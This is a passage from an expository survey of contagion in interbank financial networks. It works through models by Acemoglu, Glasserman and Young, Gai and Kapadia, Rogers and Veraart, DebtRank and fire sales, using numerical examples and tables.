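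Suppose each of four banks has an income of 100 from outside the network, owes 90 to outsiders, and both owes and is owed 50 within the network, so it has 10 to spare. One bank then loses part of its outside income. We compare three networks. In the complete network, each bank owes an equal share of its 50 to each of the others. In the ring, each bank owes all 50 to the next one. In the third network, the banks form two separate pairs, and the two banks in each pair owe each other 50.

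| Banks in default | Loss of 35, outsiders first | Loss of 60, outsiders first | Loss of 35, pro rata | Loss of 60, pro rata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Two pairs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

When outside creditors are paid first and the loss is 35, the struck bank loses its entire net worth of 10 and passes on the remaining 25. In the complete network, the other three banks lose 8.3 each and survive. In the ring, the next bank takes the full 25 and fails, as does the one after it.

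The complete network stops being the safest when the loss exceeds 40, the four banks' combined spare money. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for larger losses the complete network and the ring are both the most fragile, if the debts between banks are large enough. After a loss of 60, all four banks fail in both networks. Two survive in the paired network, because the struck bank's outside creditors lose 40 rather than the 20 they lose in the other networks. Dense networks make the best use of the banks' spare money, while weakly connected ones push more of the loss onto outside creditors.

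If several banks take the same loss, the threshold for each is the total spare money divided by the number of banks hit. If two of the four banks are hit, the threshold falls from 40 to 20.

Acemoglu and colleagues also show how to find the banks most at risk from a large shock. A bank's "harmonic distance" from the struck bank is the average number of steps a token would take to get there if it moved at random from creditor to debtor, in proportion to what each debtor owes that creditor. If the struck bank pays the others nothing and they all default, each has a shortfall equal to its interbank debt minus its distance times one bank's spare money. In the example this is 50 − 10 × distance. The distance is 3 for every bank in the complete network and 1, 2 or 3 in the ring, so every shortfall is positive and all the banks default. When banks are linked only in pairs, losses cannot travel from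 one pair to another.

### Who gets paid first

The last two columns of the table show how much these results depend on paying outsiders first. Under the pro rata rule, other banks bear only 50/140 of any shortfall at the struck bank. The complete network then withstands a loss of 60, and all its banks fail only when the loss reaches 94.

Glasserman and Young consider it hard to justify ranking outsiders ahead of banks, because both hold the same kinds of debt. Acemoglu and colleagues respond that without senior outside claims, Glasserman and Young's model implicitly caps the size of shocks and so limits contagion. For instance, if the bank hit by the shock loses its entire income of 100, the other banks lose 32 under the pro rata rule and the full 50 if outsiders are paid first.

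Acemoglu and colleagues count retail deposits, wages, taxes and loans from money market funds among the senior claims. Many of those loans are secured, so the lender can take the collateral whatever happens to other creditors. For a bank that depends on such funding, the standard measure of connectivity probably understates how much of a shortfall reaches other banks. The pro rata rule is more convincing for unsecured bonds that both banks and outsiders own.

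### When nobody knows how large the shock will be

A network's designer must choose its structure before knowing how large the shock will be, so Cabrales, Gottardi and Vega-Redondo (2014), in *Risk-sharing and contagion in networks*, ask which network minimizes expected defaults for a given distribution of shocks. In their model, firms swap claims on one another's projects instead of lending. A firm's partners share its losses starting with the first unit, so links can save a firm that would have failed alone.

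Suppose each firm in a group keeps half of its own project and spreads the other half evenly among its partners. Doubling the number of partners halves each partner's loss from a given shock, so it takes a shock twice as large to make them fail, but then twice as many fail. The larger group is safer if shocks twice as large are less than half as likely, and more dangerous if they are more than half as likely.

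This is why Cabrales and colleagues find that a single integrated network is best when large shocks are rare enough, and that the smallest possible groups are best when the tail is fat. For mixtures of the two, intermediate-sized groups can be best. Firms that choose their own partners tend to leave some groups too small. Both this paper and its published version, *Risk sharing and contagion in networks* (2017), conclude that firms should link only with others that face the same kind of risk.

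### Robust yet fragile

In a 2008 working paper, Gai and Kapadia separate the probability of contagion from the damage it does. They simulate 1,000 banks with random links. Each bank has assets of 100, of which 20 are loans spread evenly over its debtors, and a net worth of 4. A single failure can bring down a bank with four debtors, because it has lent 5 to each, while a bank with five debtors has lent 4 to each and can survive one failure.

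Gai and Kapadia wipe out one random bank's outside assets and count an episode as contagion if more than 5 per cent of banks fail. When banks have very few links, failures can't spread far. Contagion is most likely, at about 80 per cent, when banks have an average of three to four debtors. Above an average of eight, contagion occurs at most five times in 1,000 trials, but every time it does, all 1,000 banks fail. Gai and Kapadia call such a system "robust yet fragile". More links make it less likely that one bank's failure will cause another, but once failures start to spread, the extra links expose surviving banks to several failed debtors at once.

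Averages also hide this danger. In a system of 1,000 banks, five total collapses in 1,000 trials average five failed banks per trial, or half a per cent of the system. Gai and Kapadia note that these rare catastrophes look harmless in their own graph of expected defaults.

The result depends on assuming that creditors of a failed bank recover nothing. For the first bank, this is not far from the pro rata outcome, in which they would recover about a fifth of their money. The assumption matters far more for the banks that fail next. A bank that loses 5 and has a net worth of 4 is only 1 short of what it owes, so its creditors would lose about 1 per cent under the pro rata rule. With zero recovery, other banks lose everything they lent to it, on average 20. Gai and Kapadia also test a milder assumption and find that contagion is less likely but the broad pattern survives. Even then, other banks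 lose about 10.5 when a bank is 1 short, so the milder version still assumes that default destroys a great deal of value.

Some evidence supports assuming very low recoveries in the short run. Detering, Meyer-Brandis and colleagues (2018), in *Managing Default Contagion in Inhomogeneous Financial Networks*, point out that an auction three weeks after Lehman's default valued its bonds at 8.625 per cent of face value. But Herstatt's creditors eventually recovered 72 per cent of their claims. Assuming zero recovery is therefore more realistic for a creditor that must write down its claims at once than for one that can wait.

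### Contagious links

Amini, Cont and Minca (2011), in *Resilience to contagion in financial networks*, work out how far failures spread in large random networks where banks differ in how many links they have and how much they lend. They call a link contagious if the creditor would lose more than its entire net worth when the debtor fails. If only a few banks fail at first, the final number of failures is approximately the initial number multiplied by

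1 + k/(1 − r)

Here k is the average number of contagious links per bank, which is also the average number of other banks that an initial failure brings down directly. Each of those brings down r more on average, and so on. If k is 0.5, the total number of failures is 2 times the initial number when r is 0.5, 6 times when r is 0.9, and 51 times when r is 0.99. If r is above 1, contagious links connect a sizeable part of the system, and the failure of any bank in that part can bring down all the rest of it.

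The formula resembles the bound on node depth, 1/(1 − β+), because both add up a series of shrinking steps. But β+ cannot exceed 1, because under the pro rata rule a bank passes on no more than it fails to pay. With a fixed recovery rate, a small shortfall can cause large losses, so r can exceed 1.

Amini and colleagues test the formula on a simulated network of 10,000 banks modelled on Brazilian data, in which 0.1 per cent of the banks fail at first. The results match the formula well. Once the ratio of net worth to interbank lending falls below a critical value, the number of failures rises steeply.

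Forbidding contagious links would keep r at zero, but Detering and colleagues show that this may not be enough. In their model, as in data from Austria and Brazil, a few banks have far more links than the rest. Such a bank may survive any single failure but fail when several of its many debtors do, and its own failure then hits a large part of the system. They therefore derive capital requirements that increase with a bank's number of debtors, though less than proportionately. Each bank can calculate its requirement from its own loans, without seeing the rest of the network. Amini and Wu (2026), in *Local Weak Limits for Equilibrium and Risk in Economic Networks*, also use only the neighbourhoods of individual banks to estimate how losses vary across a large, sparse network, including the average loss among the worst-hit banks.

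### The worst shock of a given size

Calafiore and colleagues, whose worst-case approach requires no probabilities, also calculate the largest price movement at which no bank can default. For each bank, they divide the money it would have left after paying its debts by the most it could lose per unit of price movement. The smallest of these ratios is the largest safe price movement.

Beyond this point, the worst-case loss is at first convex, growing more and more steeply as the permitted price movement increases. A supervisor who extrapolates in a straight line from two moderate stress tests to a more severe one will therefore tend to underestimate the loss. Convexity is guaranteed only up to a second margin, past which some permitted price movement could leave a bank unable to pay its outside creditors even with everything it receives from other banks. Past that margin, the worst-case loss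 never falls as the permitted movement increases, but it may grow more slowly for a while or jump.

Two banks are enough to produce a jump. Suppose each has outside assets that exactly match its outside debts, each owes the other 1, and both must pay outsiders first. Both can pay in full. If one loses even a penny of its outside assets, it pays the other bank a penny less than it receives. The other bank then has a penny less to pay back, and the shortfall grows each round until neither pays the other anything. The unpaid debts between them go from 0 to 2. Under the pro rata rule, outside creditors would bear part of the missing penny each round, and the shortfalls would stay small.

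## Costs that default itself creates

A bank usually loses value by defaulting. Lawyers and administrators take a share of its assets, creditors wait for their money, and a hurried sale brings in less than a slower one. Jackson and Pernoud (2020), in *Credit Freezes, Equilibrium Multiplicity, and Optimal Bailouts in Financial Networks*, also count as a cost the business that a failing bank stops doing. None of this value reaches a creditor, so losses are no longer conserved. Owners and outside creditors together lose the initial shock plus whatever value default destroys.

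### A cost that grows with the hole

Glasserman and Young assume that the cost is proportional to the gap between a defaulting bank's debts and its remaining assets. If the assets fall 10 short, default destroys a further 10γ, and the creditors go 10(1 + γ) short. The shortfall equation becomes

sᵢ = (1 + γ) × max { 0 , xᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ sⱼ − wᵢ }

except that no bank can fall short by more than it owes. With a γ of 0.5, a bank whose assets cover 80 per cent of its debts pays 70 per cent, and one whose assets cover a third or less pays nothing.

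In the five-bank network, the centre previously had to lose more than 80 to make the others default. With a γ of 0.5, a loss of 57 is enough. The centre's net worth covers 10 of it, and default raises the remaining shortfall of 47 to 70.5. This is just over half of the 140 the centre owes, so each outer bank loses slightly more than its net worth of 5. A loss of 80 now costs the five banks' owners 30 and the outside creditors 90. Total losses are therefore 120, and the defaults caused the 40 above the initial loss, 35 at the centre and 5 at the outer banks.

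Contagion also stops being weak. With the loss distribution used earlier (q = 19), the chance that the centre causes the other four to default rises from 1 in 1.9 million to about 1 in 8,200, while the chance of five direct defaults stays at 1 in 11,000. Contagion becomes the more likely of the two only when γ is above about 0.45, which Glasserman and Young consider high.

The costs also build up as losses travel. Each unit that a bank fails to pay costs other banks up to β+, and if those banks are in default too, their own default costs turn this into as much as (1 + γ)β+ of new shortfalls. The dissipation rate therefore falls from 1 − β+ to 1 − (1 + γ)β+. If every bank has the same probability δ of defaulting directly, the bound on expected losses becomes

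L̄ / L̄° ≤ 1 + (1 + γ)δ / [1 − (1 + γ)β+]

The factor in the numerator is for costs at the bank where a loss arises, and the one in the denominator is for costs at every bank after it. For a β+ of 0.43 and a δ of 1 per cent, the formula gives:

| γ | Dissipation rate | Largest possible increase in expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 1.75% |
| 0.25 | 46% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 4.2% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 14% |
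| 1.2 | 5% | 41% |
| 1.33 or more | none | no bound |

The formula printed in Glasserman and Young's 2013 draft omits the factor 1 + γ from the numerator. Their 2016 survey omits it too, although the equations leading up to the formula include it. Their own figure of 4.2 per cent is correct only with the factor, as the printed formula would give 2.8 per cent. The printed formula can also fail as a bound. Suppose identical banks with a connectivity of 0.43 always suffer the same exponentially distributed loss and default 1 per cent of the time. If γ is 1, expected losses exceed the expected initial shock by 13 per cent, but the printed formula gives a maximum of only 7.1 per cent.

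When connectivity is higher, a much smaller γ weakens the bound just as much. For American firms in early 2009, a γ of 0.25 would raise Duarte and Jones's bound from 25 to 67 per cent, and a γ above about 0.47 would remove it.

### A cost that comes all at once

Rogers and Veraart (2013), in *Failure and rescue in an interbank network*, make the cost of default depend on a defaulting bank's assets instead of its shortfall. In a simple version of their model, a bank that defaults by any amount recovers only a fraction θ of its assets. If θ = 0.8, a bank with debts of 100 and assets of 99.9 pays about 80. Under Glasserman and Young's rule with γ = 0.5, it would pay 99.85.

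This jump makes contagion much easier. In the five-bank network, the loss needed to make the outer banks fail drops from 80 to 72 if θ is 0.9, and to 50 if θ is 0.7. If θ is 0.5, the outer banks fail as soon as the centre does, because the centre defaults when its assets drop below 140, and half of what remains is too little to keep the others solvent. Under the γ rule the threshold is 10 + 70/(1 + γ), so the centre can always fall slightly short of what it owes without causing another bank to fail.

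Glasserman and Young suggest in their survey that their bound can cover other kinds of default cost if γ is set high enough that the linear rule never pays creditors more than they would really get. But no finite γ is high enough if payments drop abruptly at the point of default. If a bank is one euro short, its default may destroy a fifth of its assets, which could be billions of times the shortfall.

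The jump also gives other banks a reason to rescue a failing one. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the centre loses 12, leaving it 2 short. If it defaults, it pays out 110.4 instead of 140, and the outer banks lose a total of 8.5. Giving the centre the missing 2 would cost them less. Without default costs, they would lose only 0.6, so a rescue would cost them more than it saved. Rogers and Veraart show more generally that solvent banks never have an incentive to rescue failing ones in the original Eisenberg–Noe model, which has no default costs.

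The arithmetic leaves out the difficulty of organizing such a rescue. Each outer bank would prefer the other three to pay, and the centre's outside creditors would save 21 without contributing. Creditors do sometimes pay for rescues, though, and *Bail-ins and Bailouts* gives the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management as a prominent example.

Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014) use a fixed cost of failure and link firms through shares in one another instead of debts. Dasaratha, Venkatesh and Vohra (2024), in *Optimal Bailouts in Diversified Financial Networks*, write the model as a single equation in which a firm's value is its own assets plus its share of other firms' values, minus a fixed sum if the result is below some threshold.

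Suppose two firms each have assets of 6 and own 40 per cent of the other, so each is worth 10. A firm worth less than 9 fails and loses 3 in assets. If the first firm's assets fall by 1, its value drops to 8.8, so it fails and loses 3. This lowers the second firm's value to 8.1, so it also fails and loses 3. The initial loss of 1 has caused failure costs of 6. Without those costs, the second firm would have been worth 9.5 and survived.

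Elliott, Golub and Jackson find that cascades are most dangerous when firms own a moderate share of one another and divide those holdings among a moderate number of partners. If firms have very few partners, failures cannot spread far. If they have very many, each partner loses too little from one failure to fail itself.

### Defaults that bring themselves about

The two firms in this example could also fail with no initial loss. If both failed, each would be worth 5, which is below the threshold, so their failure would satisfy the equation. The equation is also satisfied if both survive, each worth 10.

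Jackson and Pernoud study this ambiguity in networks of debt. Suppose the banks in a ring each have outside assets of 2 and owe 10 to the next bank, and a defaulting bank loses a quarter of its assets. If every bank pays in full, each has 12 and can pay its 10. But if every bank pays only 6, each has 8, defaults, loses a quarter of that, and has 6 left to pay. Both sets of payments are clearing vectors. In general, if each bank has outside assets p, owes D and loses a fraction a of its assets in default, they can all default together whenever p is less than aD.

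Payments can have more than one solution even when the banks also owe creditors outside the network. Suppose each bank in the ring also owes outsiders 10 and has outside assets of 12, so that its connectivity is 0.5. The banks could all pay in full or all pay 72 per cent. If they all paid 72 per cent, each would have 19.2 against debts of 20, and losing a quarter of that in default would leave 14.4, which is 72 per cent of 20. Under Glasserman and Young's rule, payments in this ring would have only one solution for any γ below 1.

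Most earlier studies assume the outcome with the fewest defaults. Rogers and Veraart show that letting banks fail in succession, as in the fictitious default algorithm, still finds it. This assumption is sensible if banks trust one another to pay, but in a panic they may not. Jackson and Pernoud point out that a bank that expects too little from its debtors may stop paying its own creditors, who then have to stop paying theirs.

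Jackson and Pernoud prove that such self-fulfilling defaults require debts that run in a circle, provided a bank's default costs depend only on itself and the banks that owe it money, directly or through others. If forced selling raises those costs when other banks also fail, no circle is needed. They also consider a harsher case, in which a bank pays nothing until it can pay in full, as in a crisis where insolvency holds up payments. All banks could then default together if none could cover its debts from its outside assets alone.

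Many real banks would fail that test. If a bank had the average outside leverage and connectivity of large European banks in 2010, and owed other banks as much as they owed it, its claims on them would be about four times its net worth. It could not pay its debts if those claims brought in nothing. A freeze of this kind is possible in theory even when every bank is solvent, but that doesn't make it likely, particularly if a central bank is ready to lend.

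A loan can end a freeze at no final cost. In the first ring, where each bank pays 6, a regulator could lend 2 to one bank. That bank would then have 10 and could pay its debt in full, which would let the next bank do the same, and so on around the ring. When the first bank receives the 10 it is owed, it can repay the loan. Jackson and Pernoud show that money used to break self-fulfilling defaults is always recoverable, unlike money for banks that would default even if everyone else paid. In the published version, they prove that a regulator can make every bank solvent for at most half of the total shortfall. Finding the cheapest way to do so is computationally hard because one bank may belong to several rings.

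Banks can also cancel circular debts in advance, which is called portfolio compression. In the basic model, cancelling the ring of debts among the four outer banks changed nobody's final loss, but it can change losses once default is costly. Jackson and Pernoud's survey, *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), explains that clearing every circle of debts leaves only the best outcome.

### What a bank failure costs

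Glasserman and Young find little empirical work on how much value default destroys. Their survey cites Bennett and Unal's study of American bank failures between 1986 and 2007. For the 25 largest banks in the sample, legal and administrative costs ranged from 0.33 to 13.19 per cent of the book value of assets, with a median of 5.69 per cent. Jackson and Pernoud cite higher figures from studies of corporate defaults, but those figures also include other kinds of cost. In several of these studies, the cost of an additional unit of assets in bankruptcy is 20 to 30 per cent of its value.

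Converting such figures into a γ requires knowing how insolvent the bank was, because γ measures the cost against the missing assets, not the remaining ones. If assets cover a fraction v of debts and default destroys a fraction a of the assets, γ is av/(1 − v). The table treats the book value of assets as their true value:

| Assets as a share of debts | γ if default destroys 5.69% of assets | γ if it destroys 20% | γ if it destroys 30% |
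|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A γ of 0.5, which Glasserman and Young call "quite large", is large for a bank that has lost half of what it needs to pay its debts. But for a bank that is 10 per cent short, typical legal and administrative costs alone would bring γ to 0.5, and the broader cost estimates imply a γ above 1.33, where the bound for European banks disappears.

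Lehman Brothers' γ is harder to estimate. Its creditors recovered 28 per cent of what they were owed, according to an estimate by Fleming and Sarkar that Glasserman and Young cite. The missing 72 per cent includes both losses from before the bankruptcy and losses caused by it, and nobody can separate the two exactly. A γ of 0.5 would mean that Lehman's assets covered only 52 per cent of its debts when it filed. If they had covered 80 per cent, γ would be 2.6. Fleming and Sarkar note that the abruptness of the bankruptcy may have substantially reduced what creditors recovered, which suggests a higher γ.

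A γ between 0.2 and 0.5 therefore seems realistic for the orderly closure of a bank that is 10 to 20 per cent short, and a γ above 1 for a disorderly failure or a bank that only just defaults. A γ above 1 matters for the bound because the bound assumes that losses far beyond a bank's net worth are rare. Suppose a bank has an outside leverage of 24.9, exponentially distributed losses and a 1 per cent chance of default. When it defaults, its uncovered loss averages 0.87 per cent of its outside assets. Default costs of 5.69 per cent of those assets would be 6.5 times that loss. They would add 6.5 per cent to the bank's expected losses before any other bank lost anything, compared with the 1.75 per cent that the original bound allows for the whole network.

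## Losses that spread before anyone defaults

In the basic model, the centre of the five-bank network can lose up to 10 without costing its creditors anything. But a bank that has lost half its net worth is more likely to default than before, so investors will pay less for its debt. A creditor that values its claims at market prices must record a loss, even though the centre has never missed a payment. That loss lowers the creditor's net worth, which can in turn reduce the value of the creditor's own debt.

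### A cushion above default

Glasserman and Young add this effect by making the market value of a bank's debts depend on its assets, z. The debts keep their full value, p̄, as long as z is at least (1 + k)p̄. Here k is the cushion that creditors want to see, as a fraction of the bank's debts. Below that level, each further unit of lost assets takes η off the value of the debts:

value of debts = p̄ − η[(1 + k)p̄ − z], for z between p̄ and (1 + k)p̄

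Once z falls below p̄, the bank is in default, and each further unit lost reduces the value by a full unit, or by 1 + γ if default is costly.

In their example, the centre has assets of 150 and debts of 140, and k is 1/14, so it starts exactly at the edge of its cushion. A loss of 5 lowers the value of its debts by 5η. Each outer bank holds a fourteenth of those debts and so loses 5η/14, or 0.18 if η is 0.5. In the basic model η is zero, so the outer banks lose nothing.

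A cushion hardly changes the loss needed to bring down the outer banks, which falls from 80 to 80 − 10η, but it matters more for small losses. The earlier bound on expected losses was low because defaults were rare, but here banks pass on part of every loss. Suppose η is 0.5 and all banks have a connectivity of 0.43 and start at the edge of their cushions. For any shock too small to cause a default, the links then add 9.1 per cent to the total of the initial shock and all markdowns. The earlier bound was 1.75 per cent for the same connectivity and a 1 per cent chance of default.

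Markdowns can even begin without a shock. If creditors lose confidence in the centre and want a cushion of 1/7 instead of 1/14, the value of its debts falls by 10η although its assets are unchanged. Glasserman and Young compare the process to a slippery slope and think it likely to be considerably more important than chains of defaults. (They distinguish it from a run, in which lenders withdraw their money.)

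### Where the two-thirds estimate comes from

As evidence, Glasserman and Young cite an estimate that about two thirds of counterparty credit losses in the crisis came from markdowns and only a third from defaults. The estimate comes from a press release by the Basel Committee (2011), which sets international standards for bank regulation, and the release gives no data or method for it. The release announced capital rules for "credit valuation adjustments", the markdowns a bank makes when the other party to a trade becomes less creditworthy. Earlier rules had required capital only against defaults and downgrades, and the committee expected the new charge to double the requirement for this type of risk.

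The estimate covers only losses from counterparty credit risk, mainly on derivatives. Visentin and colleagues, who also cite an estimate of four fifths from the UK's Financial Services Authority, note that banks do not revalue ordinary interbank loans in this way. Barucca, Bardoscia and colleagues (2016), in *Network Valuation in Financial Systems*, describe the estimate more broadly, as covering most of the losses that financial institutions suffered in the crisis, although they quote the original wording in a footnote. Government rescues probably also raised the share of markdowns, since they prevented defaults such as AIG's. The estimate is good evidence that markdowns were large, but it does not show how far they spread from bank to bank.

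### DebtRank

In 2012, Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced DebtRank, the best-known model of how losses spread this way. Its main rule is that if a borrower loses 10 per cent of its net worth, its lenders write 10 per cent off their loans to it. Caccioli explains that Google's PageRank algorithm was one of the model's inspirations.

In the original version, each bank passes on a loss only once. In *DebtRank*, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) use banks' balance sheets to derive a version in which losses can go round a circle of banks repeatedly. This version tracks hᵢ(t), the fraction of bank i's initial net worth lost by round t. The initial shock gives hᵢ(1) = xᵢ/wᵢ, or 1 if the shock exceeds the bank's net worth.

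The model also needs a matrix of exposures, Λ. Its entry Λᵢⱼ is the amount that bank i has lent to bank j, divided by bank i's net worth. If Λᵢⱼ is 2, a loss of 10 per cent of j's net worth costs i 20 per cent of its own. In each round, banks respond to their borrowers' latest losses:

hᵢ(t + 1) = min { 1 , hᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ [hⱼ(t) − hⱼ(t − 1)] }

The square brackets contain only the new part of each borrower's loss, so lenders do not write off the same loss twice. The limit of 1 means owners cannot lose more than they have.

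In the five-bank network, a loss of 5 halves the centre's net worth. Each outer bank therefore writes its claim of 10 down to 5 and loses its entire net worth. The owners of the five banks lose 25 in total, five times the initial shock. In the basic model, the centre had to lose 80 to do this much damage to the outer banks.

DebtRank is the special case of Glasserman and Young's function in which k is a bank's net worth divided by its debts and η is 1/k, which is 14 for the centre. Each unit the centre loses reduces the value of its debts by 14 units, so the debts are worthless once its net worth is gone.

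Losses are not conserved here because Bardoscia and colleagues mark down claims but keep every debt at face value. They count the same loss of 5 in full against the centre's owners, then multiply it and count it again against its creditors. If the centre later pays everything it owes, the outer banks get their 20 back, provided they are still in business.

### When small losses grow

As long as no bank has lost all its net worth, each round multiplies the latest losses by Λ. The total is a series like the one for node depth:

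h = (I + Λ + Λ² + Λ³ + …) h(1)

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains the terms as paths through the network, with Λ carrying the shock across one link, Λ² across two, and so on. In the series for node depth, the matrix held shares of debts, which add up to at most 1 for each bank. The entries of Λ have no such limit, because a bank can lend many times its net worth.

The largest eigenvalue of Λ determines whether the series settles. An eigenvector is a pattern of losses across the banks that keeps its proportions when multiplied by Λ, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. After many rounds, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue dominates. If that eigenvalue is below 1, the losses added each round shrink toward zero and their total approaches (I − Λ)⁻¹h(1). If it is above 1, any shock that reaches the banks responsible for the growth, however small,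 leads to growing losses until at least one bank defaults.

An example with two banks shows both cases. Suppose A and B each have a net worth of 10 and have lent each other the same amount. If each loan is 5, the largest eigenvalue is 5/10 = 0.5, and if each loan is 12, it is 12/10 = 1.2. Then A's outside assets fall in value by 1.

| New loss in each round | Loans of 5 | Loans of 12 |
|---|---|---|
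| A: initial shock | 1 | 1 |
| B: markdown of its loan to A | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| A: markdown of its loan to B | 0.25 | 1.44 |
| B: second markdown | 0.13 | 1.73 |
| A: second markdown | 0.06 | 2.07 |
| **Final loss of A** | 1.33 | 10 |
| **Final loss of B** | 0.67 | 10 |

If the initial loss were 0.01 instead of 1, the banks would lose 0.02 in total in the first case and still lose all 20 in the second. If they cancelled their loans to each other before the shock, they would lose only the initial loss.

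Some banks can survive even when the eigenvalue is above 1. A bank with no net worth left has no further losses to pass on, so Bardoscia and colleagues remove it from the matrix, and the eigenvalue for the remaining banks may be below 1. A network with a low eigenvalue can still be fragile. In the five-bank network the eigenvalue is zero, because no debts run in a circle, but a loss of 5 at the centre wipes out the other four banks in one round.

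Circles also explain why spreading loans more widely can be dangerous in this model. Caccioli describes simulations that started from a sparse network without circles and added links at random, keeping each bank's total lending and borrowing the same. The new links created circles, which made the system less stable on average.

Bardoscia and colleagues applied the model to 183 listed European banks between 2008 and 2013. They knew only each bank's total lending and borrowing, so they averaged their results across 100 estimated networks. When every bank lost 0.5 per cent of its outside assets, contagion multiplied the losses by about three in normal periods and six during the crisis. In 2008 this shock was enough to bring losses close to their maximum, while in 2013 it took a shock about five times as large.

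### The order of the models

Visentin and colleagues prove that, for every network and every shock, these models rank in the same order by how much the banks' owners lose:

Eisenberg–Noe ≤ Rogers–Veraart ≤ DebtRank with repeated rounds

Rogers and Veraart's model adds default costs to the basic model, so its losses cannot be smaller. The second inequality follows from comparing what lenders write off in each round. In Rogers and Veraart's model, lenders write off nothing until a borrower defaults, and then at most the whole loan. In DebtRank, they write off part of the loan as soon as the borrower loses anything, and all of it once the borrower defaults. Both models start from the same initial losses, so DebtRank's losses are always at least as large. The proof assumes that lenders in DebtRank recover nothing from a defaulting bank, and it does not cover the original DebtRank, in which a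 bank that has passed on a small loss cannot pass on a larger one later.

The gap between the models is largest for small shocks. After a loss of 5 at the centre of the five-bank network, owners lose 5 in the first two models and 25 in DebtRank. After a loss of 80, they lose everything they had, 30, in all three. Visentin and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of large European banks. For shocks below about 1.5 per cent of outside assets, only DebtRank produced significant further losses. Above about 3 per cent, most banks had defaulted from the shock itself, and the models roughly agreed.

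### How steep should the markdown be?

DebtRank gives the highest losses in the ordering, but they are not necessarily accurate. The typical large European bank from the last section, with claims on other banks of about four times its net worth, would have debts of about 28 times its net worth. In a system of such banks, DebtRank's largest eigenvalue would be about 4, so any loss would eventually wipe out every bank. Real banks constantly suffer small losses without this happening, so a markdown of 28 units of debt for every unit lost is far too steep, at least for a healthy bank.

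Researchers who use DebtRank have recognized the problem. *Leveraging the network* (2015) suggests that small losses may have little or no effect on the value of a bank's debts, while extreme losses make them almost worthless, so the relationship is probably an S-shaped curve. *Distress propagation in complex networks* (2015) uses a single parameter to move from the linear rule to a model in which only defaults spread losses. According to Caccioli, small shocks can still grow in one regime of this version and die out in another.

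Barucca and colleagues instead derive the markdown from what a creditor expects to receive. A claim of 1 is worth 1, minus the probability of default, plus whatever the creditor expects to recover in a default. They show that DebtRank's linear rule follows from assuming that a bank's future losses are equally likely to be anything between zero and its original net worth, and that creditors recover nothing if it defaults.

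The second assumption does most of the work. When the centre has lost 5 and has a net worth of 5 left, the first assumption gives it a 50 per cent chance of default. But it would then be at most 5 short on debts of 140. If we keep the first assumption and change only the recovery, the same loss of 5 has these effects:

| What creditors share if the centre defaults | Loss of each outer bank now | Average η |
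|---|---|---|
| All its remaining assets | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 80 per cent of its remaining assets | 1.07 | 3 |
| Nothing (DebtRank) | 5 | 14 |

In the first row, η at any point is the bank's probability of default, because creditors lose from a further fall in its assets only if it defaults. It therefore cannot exceed 1, and losses shrink at every step as long as β+ is below 1. If the banks are sound, with an η of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the links in the earlier example would add 0.004 per cent instead of 9.1. An accurate markdown is then little more than an early record of losses already included in Theorem 3.

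Default costs change this, because a loss also makes creditors more likely to bear those costs. Among identical banks with a connectivity of 0.43, losses grow from step to step if η is above 2.3, and η averages 3 in the second row. But a 50 per cent chance of default is extreme. If the loss of 5 raised the centre's probability of default from 1 to 3 per cent, each outer bank would lose only about 0.05, even with the same default costs. Losses therefore spread rapidly before default only if defaults are costly and the probability of default that creditors perceive rises sharply, as in a loss of confidence.

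Early valuation can also reduce losses. In a ring of three banks, Barucca and colleagues find that early valuation makes network losses larger than in the basic model after small shocks and smaller after large ones. Losses can be smaller because a bank that is insolvent today may recover before its debts fall due, so its creditors need not write off the whole shortfall at once. DebtRank leaves out this possibility, and the proven ordering does not extend to valuation models that include it.

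Veraart (2020), in *Distress and default contagion in financial networks*, chooses the markdown rule directly instead of deriving it from the future path of a bank's assets. This approach includes the classic default-only models as special cases, so one can compare rules and test how sensitive losses are to their parameters.

Data on actual exposures between banks suggest that the effect can be small when banks are sound. Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues (2017) used such data to study the UK banking system from 2008 to 2015 in *The decline of solvency contagion risk*, written for the Bank of England. They modelled creditors revaluing their claims whenever a borrower's probability of default changed. The risk of contagion fell markedly from its peak in the crisis and was negligible by 2015.

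## Forced selling and the withdrawal of funding

When a bank has to sell bonds in a hurry, their price falls, and other banks holding the same bonds lose money even if none of the banks owe each other anything. A bank that owns more than it owes can still fail if lenders withdraw their money or a payment it was counting on arrives too late. Both kinds of damage can begin without a default, so the Glasserman–Young bounds don't cover them.

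### A sale that causes the next sale

A fire sale often starts with leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its net worth. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95, so its net worth is 5 and its leverage is 20. If the assets lose 1 in value, net worth falls to 4 and leverage rises to almost 25. To bring leverage back to 20, the bank must shrink its assets from 99 to 80, so it sells almost a fifth of them and uses the money to repay debt.

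Suppose all banks are like this one and hold the same asset, and that the price falls by 1 per cent when each sells 19. Suppose also, for simplicity, that they sell at the old price, so the fall affects only what they keep. Each bank then loses 0.8 on its remaining 80 and has to sell again.

| Round | Loss of each bank | Net worth left | Sales to restore leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial shock | 1.00 | 4.00 | 19.0 |
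| First price fall | 0.80 | 3.20 | 15.2 |
| Second | 0.51 | 2.69 | 9.7 |
| Third | 0.28 | 2.41 | 5.2 |
| All later ones | 0.24 | 2.17 | 4.6 |

Each bank ends up losing 2.8 instead of 1 and keeps only 43 of its original 100 in assets, though none has defaulted. If the banks owe one another nothing, the network's contribution would be zero under the tighter version of Theorem 3.

### What limits the loss instead

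In a fire sale, the size of the next loss depends on how much banks sell for each unit they lose, how far the price falls for each unit sold, and how much of the asset they still hold. In the example, the product of these three factors starts at 0.8, but unlike β+, it can exceed 1. If sales lowered the price twice as much, the first price fall would cost each bank 1.6, more than the initial shock, and the total loss would be 4.7 out of a net worth of 5. The losses would shrink only because the banks had so little of the asset left. With the original price effect but a starting leverage of 10, the total loss would have been 1.7.

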